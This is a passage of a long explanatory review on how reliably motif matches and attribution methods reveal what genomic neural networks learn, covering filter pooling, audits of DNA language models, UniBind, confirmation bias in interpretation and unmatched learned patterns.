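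A match can be irrelevant to the task. The other 35 matches in the first design were to proteins whose motifs played no part in it. At this threshold, chance should produce a false match for at most about one in ten meaningless filters, but the observed rate was more than twice that. This is probably because the filters held fragments of planted motifs. A fragment is still a well-defined pattern, and it might resemble one of the hundreds of entries in JASPAR.

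A network can learn a motif even when no filter matches it. The network with a window of 2 must have detected the planted motifs somewhere, because it could not have reached an AUROC of 0.966 here otherwise. Koo and Eddy illustrate how this can happen with one filter that detects GTG and another that detects CAC. If pooling keeps their positions, the second layer can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC, and both from a CAC and a GTG with three bases between them. If each pooling window covers 20 bases, the second layer cannot distinguish the three, and the network can succeed only if single filters learn the whole motif.

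They confirmed this in the network without pooling, where 84.7% of second-layer filters matched a planted motif, compared with 0.7% of first-layer filters. When they added a third convolutional layer and pooled only after it, the whole motifs moved to the third layer, where 89.1% of filters matched a planted motif, compared with 0% in the first layer and 0.6% in the second. A researcher who had looked at only the first two layers would have concluded that the network had learned nothing recognisable.

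The number of matching filters is also a poor guide to a motif's importance. All 12 motifs were equally common in the data, but the number of filters matching each one varied. Koo and Eddy attribute this to how easily training finds each motif from a random start. In the design with a window of 25, raising the number of filters from 30 to 120 lowered the share that matched a planted motif from 98.0% to 88.7%, because the early filters had already solved the task and the others had little left to learn.

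The team found the same pattern on real DNA, using data from binding experiments on the same 12 proteins. They counted a match as relevant if the motif belonged to one of those proteins. The network without pooling was slightly more accurate than the one with a pooling window of 25 (AUROC 0.918 against 0.903), but only 2.0% of its first-layer filters had a relevant match, compared with 74.7% for the other network. Ranking the two networks by match rate would have put the less accurate one first.

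### How far one match should shift belief

In the network with a window of 2, a filter that holds a planted motif will nearly always match a motif in JASPAR, since the planted motifs came from there. Of the 149 filters that did not hold one, 35 (23%) also matched a JASPAR motif. As a rough estimate, then, a match multiplies the odds that a filter holds a planted motif by about four.

Only one filter in 150 held a planted motif, so a match raises the probability that a filter holds one from 0.7% to about 3%, or one correct match out of 36. Starting from even odds, the same match would raise it to about 80%. In the design with a window of 25, 99% of matches are correct. The same Tomtom result can therefore be nearly worthless or nearly conclusive, depending on the network's design, and the network's accuracy doesn't show which.

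A match from the first layer is even weaker evidence that the network has learned its task. Koo and Eddy trained two networks whose first-layer filters were only three bases long, too short for most of the motifs. The network with a window of 2 solved the task (AUROC 0.968), while the one with a window of 50 did badly (0.648). In the first network 23.3% of the filters matched a motif in JASPAR, compared with 16.0% in the second, and no filter in either matched a planted motif. Finding one match therefore multiplies the odds that the network solved the task by only about 1.5.

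A researcher learns much more by predicting which protein binds and then finding that protein's motif than by finding that a filter resembles any motif in JASPAR. Matches to any JASPAR motif were about four times as common in the design with a window of 25 as in the design with a window of 2, while matches to one of the 12 planted motifs were about 140 times as common. The second figure rests on a single filter in the design with a window of 2, so it could easily be off by a factor of several, but the gap is too large to be an accident.

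A match may identify a family of proteins rather than a single protein. *DeepVRegulome* (2025), a collection of networks that predict the effects of genetic variants, compares what the networks learned with JASPAR 2024 to assess its biological accuracy. It could pair 190 of its transcription factors with a JASPAR entry. Another 17 networks, about 10%, matched the motif of a close relative instead. Related proteins often bind nearly identical sequences, so these matches are probably reasonable, but they leave open which member of the family each network has learned to recognise.

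The estimates above also depend on knowing which motifs are irrelevant. On real DNA, a match to the motif of a protein that the experiment did not target may be an error, or it may reflect a partner that binds alongside the targeted protein.

### Better matches at the same accuracy

Like pooling, the choice of activation function, which transforms each filter's output, changes the match rate. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values as they are. *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) replaces ReLU in the first layer with an exponential function, which keeps weak activations near zero and greatly amplifies strong ones. Later layers can remove moderate noise from a ReLU filter, but they have difficulty removing noise that an exponential has amplified, so training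 can succeed only if the filters respond to little besides the motif.

With exponential activations, 93.8% of the filters in a network with a window of 2 matched a planted motif on the same artificial task, as did 95.3% in a deeper network with four convolutional layers. Accuracy was about the same as with ReLU. On real binding data, 58.4% of the exponential filters in the deeper network matched a motif of one of the 12 proteins, compared with 1.1% of the ReLU filters.

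In that real-data experiment, many of the deeper network's other filters matched proteins outside the 12, including GATA1 and CTCF. These motifs appeared in all ten copies that Koo and Ploenzke trained from different random starts. The data came from K562 cells, in which GATA1 is active. Chance fragments would probably not recur so consistently, so these are more likely to be motifs of real partners than errors.

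The team tested whether the exponential's steepness was responsible. A ReLU with a slope of 400 didn't help, but several ordinary functions did after the team shifted and rescaled them to resemble an exponential over the relevant range. The useful property seems to be a threshold away from zero with a sharp rise beyond it. Novakovsky and colleagues later used the exponential in ExplaiNN's filters for the same reason.

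The change also improved attribution scores. In a second artificial task, Koo and Ploenzke labeled a sequence positive if it contained at least three motifs from a set of five proteins, then checked whether scores were higher inside the planted motifs than elsewhere. Networks with similar accuracy differed noticeably on this test, and the exponential gave the best results for both a shallow and a deep design. Among the attribution methods, in silico mutagenesis was the most reliable, followed by DeepSHAP. Nagai and colleagues argue that, in general, the reliability of attribution depends strongly on the function the network has learned. A method may therefore miss a known motif because the method is flawed or because the network is noisy, even if it predicts well.

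A larger simulation gave more encouraging results. *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?*, a 2025 preprint, tests several kinds of network, including ones with stacked convolutions and with attention, on more than 1,000 artificial genetic architectures (rules by which motifs determine an outcome). A single convolutional layer was enough to discover motifs, and most designs could model motifs and their interactions. Reading filters and using gradients recovered overlapping sets of motifs, but each approach missed some that the other found. Networks with attention were accurate, but in some settings accuracy and interpretability were more closely linked in other designs.

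This is compatible with Koo and Eddy. A network with one convolutional layer has no later convolution in which to assemble fragments, so its filters have to learn more of each motif. The preprint's conclusion that most models are interpretable to an extent is also conditional on the researchers having correctly specified how the data arose. They meet that condition in a simulation because they wrote the rule and built it from motifs. In real regulatory DNA, proteins help one another bind, motifs have preferred positions, and sequence composition is uneven, so nobody can say in advance that a list of motifs is the right description. The simulation is good evidence that networks can learn motifs when motifs are what matters, but whether motifs are what matters for a particular protein in a particular cell still has to be checked.

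### An audit on real binding data

Zhou and colleagues ran the check for five proteins. CTCF and MAX were positive controls, on which they said any valid method must succeed. They used SP1 and TBP to test whether methods find motifs or only background composition, and GATA1, which has a short motif, to test how precisely a method can locate a site. They trained the networks on about 289,000 sequences. The 11,500 test sequences all came from chromosome 9, which was excluded from training.

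The team adapted three genome language models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, to predict binding. They applied five explanation methods to each model: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on many altered copies of a sequence. The categorical Jacobian measures how a change at one position alters the network's predictions at every other position, and the team averaged these effects into one score per base.

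They first compared the methods with one another. The highest average rank correlation between two methods' scores was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. For integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, it was −0.021. They also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

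The methods do disagree, but the summary figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. Two lists of 20 with a Jaccard similarity of 0.494 share about 13 positions. Han and Kim (2026) reanalyze the audit in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* and calculate that chance would give a similarity of 0.02. The rank correlations cover every base in the sequence, and most bases probably matter little, so much of the comparison is between rankings of unimportant positions. The methods also measure different things. The categorical Jacobian, for instance, describes dependence between positions, not their contribution to a binding prediction. Still, agreement is low enough that a researcher who uses one method can't assume another would have given the same answer.

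The second experiment was the hiding test of faithfulness. The team also ran it in reverse, starting with a fully hidden sequence and restoring bases in order of importance. With CTCF and Nucleotide Transformer v3, in silico mutagenesis gave the fastest fall, and DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian gave the slowest. Differences between the methods appeared within the first 20 to 50 bases, about the scale of a motif. Integrated gradients did best across most of the five proteins, though no method did best in every case.

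Han and Kim found that this kind of test can fail regardless of the explanation being tested, because it assumes that a network predicts no binding when every base is hidden. Their CTCF network gave a fully hidden sequence a score of 0.596, above its threshold for predicting binding. As they hid more bases, the score first fell from 0.676 to 0.555, then rose to 0.767 with a quarter of the sequence hidden. Hidden bases evidently acted as a signal themselves. In DNABERT-2, which divides DNA into multi-base tokens, hiding bases also changes how the sequence is divided. Hiding 50 bases of 512 raised the number of tokens from about 112 to 186, so part of any fall in the prediction may come from the new tokens. Han and Kim did not test Nucleotide Transformer v3, so their results do not invalidate the audit's main curves, but they give good reason to check the fully hidden score first.

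In the third experiment, the team compared each method's highest-scoring stretch of motif length with binding sites from a database called UniBind. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, the overlap was good for CTCF, close to zero for SP1 and TBP, and typically between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX and GATA1. MAX was a positive control, so by the team's own rule every method failed on it. More likely, MAX is not an easy case. Zhou and colleagues describe its motif as long, but the annotated sites are 10 bases, one shorter than GATA1's.

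Raw overlaps are also not directly comparable between proteins, because a longer motif is easier to hit by accident. For a motif of length L in a window of N bases, Han and Kim give the overlap to expect by chance as

π = L / (N − L + 1)

In a window of 512 bases this is 0.038 for CTCF and 0.020 for MAX. Binding sites also cluster near the centre of the window, because researchers centre each sequence on the peak of the experimental signal. An explanation that knew only this would reach about 0.07 for CTCF. Han and Kim therefore rescale the observed overlap s so that chance becomes 0 and perfect overlap 1:

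adjusted overlap = (s − π) / (1 − π)

Using integrated gradients, they applied this to networks they had trained themselves. The table shows their results next to the share of the audit's sequences that have a UniBind site.

| Protein | Sequences with a UniBind site | Adjusted overlap, mean over training runs | Network's score for real sites | Network's score for random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
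| CTCF | 41% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| GATA1 | 35% | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| MAX | 26% | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SP1 | 11% | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| TBP | 5% | −0.01 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

GATA1, which the audit had treated as a hard case, came second by mean score. SP1 and TBP were at chance. Scores varied considerably between runs, however. GATA1 scored between 0.48 and 0.49 in three runs and 0.32 and 0.27 in two others, although the networks were equally accurate. A comparison based on one trained network could have ranked GATA1 above or below MAX.

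### Why SP1 and TBP failed

The explanation methods, the networks or UniBind could have caused the zero overlap. If the methods were the cause, all five would have missed an SP1 motif that the networks were using. That is possible, but the same methods did find the CTCF motif, which is not much longer (19 annotated bases against 15).

The evidence that the networks do not rely on the motif is stronger. In Han and Kim's tests, the SP1 and TBP networks scored uniformly random sequence, which will hardly ever contain a good site for either protein, higher than real sites. These scores may be partly arbitrary because random sequence is unlike anything in the training data, and the MAX network also scored it highly even though the method recovered MAX's motif. A second comparison avoids that problem. Han and Kim trained simple classifiers that used only how often short words occurred in each sequence.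 For SP1 and TBP, the best of these came within about 0.09 of the full network's AUROC, while for CTCF the gap was 0.32. A network can therefore do nearly as well on SP1 and TBP without locating any motif.

This supports the suspicion of Zhou and colleagues that composition confounds the explanations, though the details differ. They had chosen SP1 as a GC-rich case and TBP as an AT-rich one. In Han and Kim's data, the sequences around both proteins' sites are 58% G and C, probably because TBP's short AT-rich site lies in promoters that are otherwise GC-rich. The networks could not have identified bound sequences by their overall share of G and C, because Han and Kim had matched it in their unbound controls. They must have used something finer, such as the frequencies of short subsequences. Zhou and colleagues describe matching their controls by chromosome and length only. If they did not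 also match composition, the networks in the audit could have relied on it even more easily than those in the reanalysis.

Two interventions could show whether a given network uses a known motif. Nagai and colleagues explain that removing a feature tests whether it is necessary, and inserting it into random sequences tests whether it is sufficient. For SP1, insertion would be of little use because random sequence already scores 0.95, which leaves almost no room for the score to rise. Replacing the annotated site with other bases is the better test. If the prediction stays the same, an explanation that leaves the site out is right.

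UniBind's construction decides how much weight the overlap figures can bear. Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues (2021), in *UniBind*, describe the procedure:

1. Take the regions that a ChIP-seq experiment found for one protein and the protein's motif from JASPAR.
2. Adjust the motif's matrix until it best separates these regions from other genomic sequences with the same share of G and C.
3. Find thresholds for the matrix score and for the distance from the centre of the signal, so that high-scoring sites near the centre stand out.
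4. Keep at most one site per region, the one with the highest score.

A stricter collection keeps an experiment only if its adjusted matrix still resembles the JASPAR original (a Tomtom p-value below 0.05) and its sites cluster near the centre of the signal. This collection contains about 56 million sites for 644 proteins in eight species.

Each of these sites is predicted by a motif matrix within an experimentally bound region, although Zhou and colleagues call the sites experimentally validated. There is good evidence that the predictions are useful. Riudavets Puig and colleagues found that the sites are more conserved in evolution than their surroundings and than sites predicted with JASPAR matrices alone, though they expect some of the sites to have no biological function. UniBind is still partly circular as a standard for explanations, because an explanation scores well when it places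 the protein where a JASPAR matrix does.

Errors in UniBind seem unlikely to explain the zeros. They would lower the overlap, but probably not to chance unless nearly all the annotated SP1 and TBP sites were wrong. The location of the highest scores is also evidence against this explanation. For CTCF, Han and Kim found the top-scoring position at base 230 of the window, close to the annotated site at base 236. For SP1 it was at base 5, while the annotated site was at base 244. If UniBind had picked the wrong one of several SP1 sites, the true one should usually also lie near the middle, where the experimental signal is strongest.

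The networks may have ignored the motif partly because many bound regions have no annotated site in UniBind. A ChIP-seq experiment also picks up DNA that the protein touches only through another protein, and *ChIPSummitDB* (Czipa, Schiller and colleagues, 2020) notes that a substantial fraction of bound regions lack the protein's own site. If about half of the audit's sequences were unbound controls, roughly four in five CTCF regions had a UniBind site, compared with one in four for SP1 and one in ten for TBP. A network gains little by learning the SP1 motif when most of the SP1 regions it has to recognise have no annotated SP1 site. Ranking the five proteins by the share of regions with a UniBind site gives nearly the same order as ranking them by adjusted overlap. This would be expected if the training data determined whether the networks needed the motif, but five proteins are too few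 to prove it.

The one-site-per-region rule matters most for the proteins on which the methods do well. If a region contains two real sites, an explanation that gives its highest scores to the one the rule excludes gets no credit. An explanation also gets no credit for finding a mode of binding that the protein's JASPAR matrix does not describe.

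## How does confirmation bias enter the comparison?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) stresses that it is usually unwitting. Unlike a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose, people with this bias build one without noticing, even when they have no stake in the answer. It can therefore affect careful researchers who have no wish to mislead anyone.

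Nickerson describes a 1960 task in which the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. They could propose other triplets, and Wason told them whether each one fitted. People tended to guess a rule such as "successive even numbers" and then propose only triplets that obeyed it, such as 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", every answer is yes and they never discover their mistake. A triplet that breaks the guessed rule, such as 3, 5, 7, also gets a yes, which shows that the guess is wrong.

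Confirmation bias can lead a researcher to accept an explanation method because it finds familiar motifs. For CTCF and other proteins with strong motifs, a method that ignores the network and reports whatever recurs in the input will find them too. Testing the method on a network trained on shuffled labels would reveal the problem, because the method would still report the motifs even though that network had no chance to learn which sequences the protein binds.

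In Nickerson's terms, an observation is diagnostic only if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals, and people often consider only the hypothesis they favour. Someone who forgets how often a poor explanation method also finds the CTCF motif will treat finding it as near-proof that a method is good.

### Where the bias enters a study

Explanation methods often disagree, as the audit by Zhou and colleagues showed, so a researcher who tries several can choose among their motifs. The most familiar motifs will naturally seem to come from the method that works. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction by a network that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. When the explanations conflicted, participants said which they would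 rely on and why. In 32% of cases they chose the explanation that better fitted their intuition, and in 33% they cited the method's theory or how recently it had appeared. Of the 14 participants who met such conflicts in their own work, only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Researchers who study explanations can also show confirmation bias. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of explanations for language models, reports that its own researchers had rated highlighted text as good when it marked the words they would have chosen themselves. They call this "explanation confirmation bias".

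Choosing a method because it finds the CTCF motif is reasonable, since that is what a positive control is for. But it is a mistake to then use the same match as evidence that the method's explanation is right.

Researchers have similar freedom in choosing the match threshold. Published studies have accepted Tomtom matches at E-values from 0.01 to 0.1, so a researcher who sees the results first can pick a looser cut-off and gain matches without breaking any convention. Researchers can also change what counts as a match. Deming and colleagues reported a strict count of successes and two looser ones, but a reader who saw only the highest would get a more favorable impression of the results.

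Next come the examples that the researcher puts in the figures. Suppose an explanation has nothing to do with binding but overlaps the known site by chance in 10% of sequences. Someone who inspects 100 sequences will find ten good examples on average, and the probability of finding at least three is

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ − 4,950 × 0.1² × 0.9⁹⁸ ≈ 0.998

Three good examples are almost no evidence if the researcher picked them from a hundred sequences. If the researcher inspected only three sequences and all three were good, the probability of that happening by chance would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand, assuming each sequence independently has a 10% chance of looking good. A figure showing the three examples can look the same in both cases.

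A chance rate of 10% is plausible. If a method highlights a random 19-base stretch of a 512-base sequence, the stretch will touch a CTCF site near the centre about 7% of the time and cover at least half of it about 4% of the time. Even if only stretches that cover at least half the site count as good examples, someone who inspects 100 sequences has about a 74% chance of finding at least three.

Bias can also enter when the researcher names a filter after its nearest database entry. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, describe a similar problem in medicine. A clinician who sees an explanation that highlights fat in the liver may conclude that the network has learned to detect fatty liver, because that is the condition a clinician would recognise there, but the explanation shows only which parts of the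 image mattered. Similarly, a filter's resemblance to the PAX6 motif concerns only a sequence pattern, while the label "PAX6" suggests that a particular protein binds there. The label makes a researcher likely to search the literature on PAX6 and much less likely to look up the other proteins with similar motifs. Listing every entry that passed the match threshold would keep those alternatives in view.

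Nickerson quotes Francis Bacon, who complained in 1620 that people "mark the events where they are fulfilled" and pass over the failures. Researchers can do something similar with patterns that match no known biology, by setting them aside as noise or presenting them as possible discoveries. If matches count in the explanation method's favour and mismatches never count against it, the comparison can't show that the method is bad.

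Some patterns that match nothing in the database are noise, and researchers have good ways to find out, such as checking whether a pattern reappears in retrained networks. Confirmation bias enters when they apply these checks only to unmatched patterns. The checks then remove noise that doesn't match the database but leave in noise that happens to match it, so the final list overstates how well the network's patterns agree with the database.

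### How common these practices are

Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025 that appeared to use interpretable machine learning in genomics. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the full text of each paper, guided by ten worked examples, and then checked its own answers against the text. It found that:

- 86% of the papers used only one explanation method;
- nearly half relied on visual inspection, meaning that someone judged by eye whether the explanation made sense;
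- 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation with laboratory experiments;
- most showed between one and three successes, typically without disclosing how many other cases the researchers had examined or whether any had failed.

These figures cover a wider field than networks trained on DNA. The team searched only abstracts, for terms such as "interpretability", "SHAP" and "attention mechanism" paired with terms such as "protein" or "gene expression". It did not search for "motif", "DeepLIFT" or "in silico mutagenesis", so it could have missed papers whose abstracts described their work as motif discovery. It could also have picked up studies that used SHAP to rank genes in blood samples, or that used attention only to improve predictions. Visual inspection may be less common in studies of transcription factor binding, where researchers can search motif databases.

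Automated reading adds some error, though probably not much. One author checked 100 randomly chosen papers by hand and agreed with the language model on 98% of the answers. Agreement was lowest, at 96%, on the type of validation. That 4% error rate is larger than the 2.81% of papers with laboratory tests, and a sample of 100 would contain only about three such papers. Laboratory tests are therefore clearly rare, but their true share could be, say, 5% rather than 2.81%. Errors of this size hardly matter for the figures of 86% and "nearly half".

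The language model was instructed not to record an unexpected result as a failure if the paper presented it as a "novel finding". That makes sense in a count of admitted failures, but it means the survey can't distinguish papers that had no failures from papers that presented their failures as novel findings.

A paper that shows three good examples has not necessarily cherry-picked them, because figures have limited space and the three may be typical. The survey's firmer result is that readers usually can't tell whether the examples are typical.

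### When the search for a network rewards agreement

Bias can act before anyone looks at a motif, if agreement with known biology helps to decide which network the researcher keeps. An informal version is to retrain a network until its filters look right. Zhang, Gou and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge*, made the preference explicit in a program called BioNAS. It proposes network designs, trains each one and scores it with the reward

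R = −(L + λK)

L is the network's prediction error on data it did not train on. K is the distance from each known motif to the closest first-layer filter, averaged over the motifs. The weight λ sets how much agreement with known motifs counts. A second network learns from the rewards to propose better designs.

BioNAS favours network designs that tend to learn the known motifs in a readable form. It doesn't copy the motifs into filters, because each network's weights depend only on the data.

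There is a good argument for favouring networks whose filters agree with known motifs. Koo and Eddy showed that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how readable their filters are, so a researcher may as well choose the readable one. In a test with 216 designs and a planted MYC motif, Zhang and colleagues found that setting λ, the weight on agreement, between 0.1 and 1 gave much more recognisable filters with little or no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell when λ was 10 or more. The search chose filters 14 bases long when agreement had little weight and 20 bases long when it dominated, probably because a longer filter can hold a whole motif.

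The best evidence for BioNAS comes from motifs that the reward left out. Zhang and colleagues planted the motifs of CTCF, IRF and MYC in artificial sequences but rewarded agreement with only CTCF and IRF. They then compared 100 networks of the favoured designs with 100 others with the same spread of prediction errors. The favoured networks came closer to the MYC motif. The result held when the team left CTCF or IRF out of the reward instead.

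This test is fair but easy, because all three proteins had a motif that fits into a filter, so a search for designs with motif-like filters was likely to help with the third. Real proteins can be harder. For example, the networks in the audit seem to have predicted SP1 binding mostly from sequence composition. K depends only on a filter's appearance, not on its effect on the prediction, so a search on SP1 data could favour a network that displays the SP1 motif but barely uses it.

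When a program searches through network designs and rewards those whose filters resemble known motifs, a match in the winning design is very weak evidence that networks learn those motifs unaided. Suppose one design in ten produces a filter resembling a given motif. If the program tries 50 designs and keeps the closest match, the chance that the winner has such a filter is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The filter may still be a genuine feature of the winning network.

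Motifs that were not part of the reward still count as evidence. Zhang and colleagues also applied BioNAS to 333 experiments that had located proteins on RNA in living cells, rewarding agreement with motifs measured on short synthetic RNAs outside cells. The filter for U2AF2, a protein that helps the cell find the end of an intron, showed the rewarded motif and also the AG that marks that end. The rewarded motif did not include the AG, so the network must have learned it from the data. The AG is textbook biology, so it counts as a recovered pattern. For three other proteins, QKI, RBFOX2 and RBM5, the filters showed extra bases beside the rewarded motif, which Zhang and colleagues left for others to test in the laboratory.

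Researchers who use known biology to select a network can keep some motifs out of the selection and save them for testing, as they do with data.

### Evidence that people accept misleading explanations

In the best-known demonstration, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that mark the pixels most important to an image classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained a network on shuffled labels. If a method describes what a network has learned, its output should change considerably in both tests.

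Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM gave almost the same picture however many of the network's layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The pictures had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. An edge detector produces strikingly similar pictures without using a network, and the team warns that a person who reads the edges as an explanation risks confirmation bias. For DNA, the equivalent of an edge detector is an ordinary motif-finding program, which finds recurring sequence patterns without using the network.

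The methods common in genomics did better. With integrated gradients, a bird in the image stayed visible after the weights were randomised, but the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. The bird stayed visible partly because the method multiplies by the input, which carries the structure of the image into the scores. This should matter less for DNA, where every position contains one 1 and three 0s, so the multiplication alone doesn't make a motif stand out from its surroundings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT also responds to randomised weights.

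Later work also made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Researchers still use the original test, for example on a new type of image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Applying it to a DNA model requires no new training. A researcher can randomise the weights, run the explanation method again and count how many patterns still match the database.

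These tests show that a method can mislead, but not how often people are misled. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied this with data scientists and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first gave 11 participants data and models with six kinds of problem, most of which they planted. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38. Even with an explanation tool, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. One noticed that the age of 38 had a surprisingly large effect, could not say why, and concluded that it "makes sense".

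The team then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them manipulated explanations, with the variable names swapped so that the least important variable appeared to be the most important. Participants rated the manipulated explanations just as reasonable as the real ones. Those who saw them were less confident in the model, but few voiced suspicion, and they were as willing as the others to deploy it.

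The manipulated explanations should have clashed with what participants expected, so this is not quite confirmation bias. The result suggests that people can find a story that makes almost any explanation seem plausible. Biologists have plenty of material for such stories in motif databases and the large literature on many proteins. But the participants were judging income data in a survey with little at stake, and biologists examining their own protein may be more careful.

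*HIVE* (2021) measured something closer to confirmation bias. Participants saw an image classifier's prediction with an explanation, and tended to believe the prediction whether or not it was correct. They were somewhat more confident when it was correct, so the explanations carried some information.

### The defence of expert inspection

Many biologists check explanations by eye, and they have reasons to. An expert can recognise a half-motif that Tomtom rejects, and may notice an assay bias that a database search can miss or even label as a motif. Experience also seems to help people stay sceptical. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer were less confident that the explanations and the models were reasonable, though the correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27).

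Zhou and colleagues reply that confirmation bias is inevitable in this practice, because people notice the cases that fit and dismiss the others as noise. They add that people can miss an explanation that falls beside the true site, and that an explanation can agree with biology by coincidence while the network does something else. "Inevitable" is probably too strong, given the effect of experience. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because inspection tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the network.

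They recommend setting quantitative criteria before looking at any explanation, and reporting the results for all test sequences. In a method from Cinà and colleagues, the researcher states a hypothesis in the form "if A, then B" and calculates how often B holds among all the cases where A does. For GATA1, A could be that the sequence contains an annotated site and the network predicts binding, and B that at least half of the total attribution falls within the site. The result is a percentage for the whole dataset, so the researcher cannot choose which examples to report.

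A fixed cut-off such as one half treats a narrow pass and a clear one alike, so Cinà and colleagues also measure how similar the explanations are to one another. Their procedure still tests only whether the explanations fit the hypothesis. A method that ignored the network and highlighted every GATA motif would score very well, so the researcher also needs a control in which the network has learned nothing.

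The same control can make expert inspection more reliable. A colleague can mix explanations from the trained network with those from a randomised copy and hide which is which. If the expert finds both sets equally plausible, the plausibility did not come from anything the network learned.

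## What are the learned patterns that match nothing known?

A learned pattern with no match in a database may be a piece of a known motif, an effect of the laboratory method, a stretch of DNA that has copied itself around the genome, or a binding preference that nobody has described. Computer checks can distinguish many of these cases and cost far less than a laboratory experiment, so they should come first.

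### Fragments, empty filters and fused motifs

Often the pattern is part of a known motif. Koo and Eddy showed that networks with narrow pooling windows spread a motif over several filters. Each piece may then be too short to match anything significantly. Patterns from attribution scores can also cover only part of a binding site. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (Liu, Jessa and colleagues, 2026) reports a core CTCF motif and a separate upstream one, which arise because different parts of the protein touch different stretches of DNA. The upstream pattern might match nothing in a database that held only the core. A researcher can identify it as part of the CTCF site if most of its occurrences lie at the same distance from a CTCF core.

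These patterns come from the Human Development Multiomic Atlas (HDMA), a project of the Greenleaf laboratory at Stanford. The team measured chromatin accessibility and gene activity in 817,740 cells from 12 human fetal organs and sorted the cells into 203 types. For each type they trained a ChromBPNet network, which reads 2,114 bases of DNA, and then extracted patterns with DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco.

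A pattern may also contribute nothing to the network's predictions. Every filter responds to some stretches of DNA more than to others, so the usual procedure produces a motif even from a useless filter. One test is to switch the filter off and see whether the predictions change. Another is to retrain the network, because random leftovers should differ between copies. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) introduced BPNet in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. They trained five networks on different parts of their data and found that the motifs reappeared robustly. Passing this test rules out chance, but an assay bias would reappear just as reliably.

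Sometimes most of the patterns a network learns are suspect. Liu and colleagues discarded four cell types because the networks predicted poorly, generally where data were scarce. They discarded ten more that had passed this accuracy check, after inspecting the learned patterns and finding mostly low-complexity sequence, such as runs of one or two bases.

The team also tested individual patterns. They located each pattern's occurrences in the accessible regions of a cell type, averaged the attribution scores across those occurrences and compared the average with the original pattern. If the correlation was below 0.9, they dropped that pattern's occurrences in that cell type. A pattern that the clustering program had assembled from noise would probably fail this test.

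Two known motifs can also lie next to each other so regularly that the extraction program reports them as one long pattern, called a composite motif. Tomtom may then find no good match for the whole, although each half would match. Splitting the pattern and searching with each half usually settles what it consists of, but leaves open whether the two motifs work together. Liu and colleagues tested this for 138 pairs:

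1. Take 100 inaccessible stretches of the genome and predict their accessibility.
2. Insert motif A alone, motif B alone, and both together in every orientation and at every spacing from 0 to 200 bases.
3. Compare the effect of the pair with the sum of the separate effects.

The predictions are natural logarithms, so adding effects means multiplying accessibility. If A alone doubles the predicted accessibility and B alone triples it, the two would together increase it sixfold if they acted independently. The team called a pair synergistic if the joint effect was significantly larger than expected from independent motifs and exceeded that expectation by at least 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, or about 16%. The pair in this example would need to reach about sevenfold.

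Of the 138 pairs, 67 were synergistic and 53 were not. The team did not classify the other 18 because attribution scores showed that the network was responding to bases other than the inserted motifs. One of the 67 was a positive control. It combines an E-box, a motif that the proteins TWIST1 and TCF4 bind together, with a motif that ALX4 binds. The network predicted the strongest effect at a spacing of 5 bases, the arrangement in which the proteins touch in a crystal structure. For the 53 non-synergistic pairs, the long pattern may show only that the two motifs often occur side by side.

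### Real motifs that the database lacks

Motif databases have gaps, so a learned pattern that matches nothing in them may still be a real motif. For example, when Avsec and colleagues trained BPNet on data from mouse cells, earlier studies disagreed about the motif for Nanog, one of the proteins that keep embryonic stem cells unspecialised. BPNet's attribution scores highlighted the sequence TGAT in the middle of a Nanog binding site, but the team could not tell from the literature whether this was the Nanog motif.

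TF-MoDISco produced three Nanog patterns, and researchers largely used evidence from outside the network to identify them. All three had the strongest binding signal around a shared TCA (part of TGAT read on the opposite strand). The main pattern closely resembled GCCATCA, which Nanog binds in a test-tube experiment. The other two contained AATGGGC, the sequence Nanog binds in a crystal structure. One of these had an extra GG that the structure doesn't explain. The researchers ruled out Sox2 and Pbx as the cause, but could not exclude an unknown partner protein.

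Searches of newer or broader collections of known patterns, such as the codebook by Jolma and colleagues, should come early because they are quick. A learned pattern that matches one in these collections then counts as recovered.

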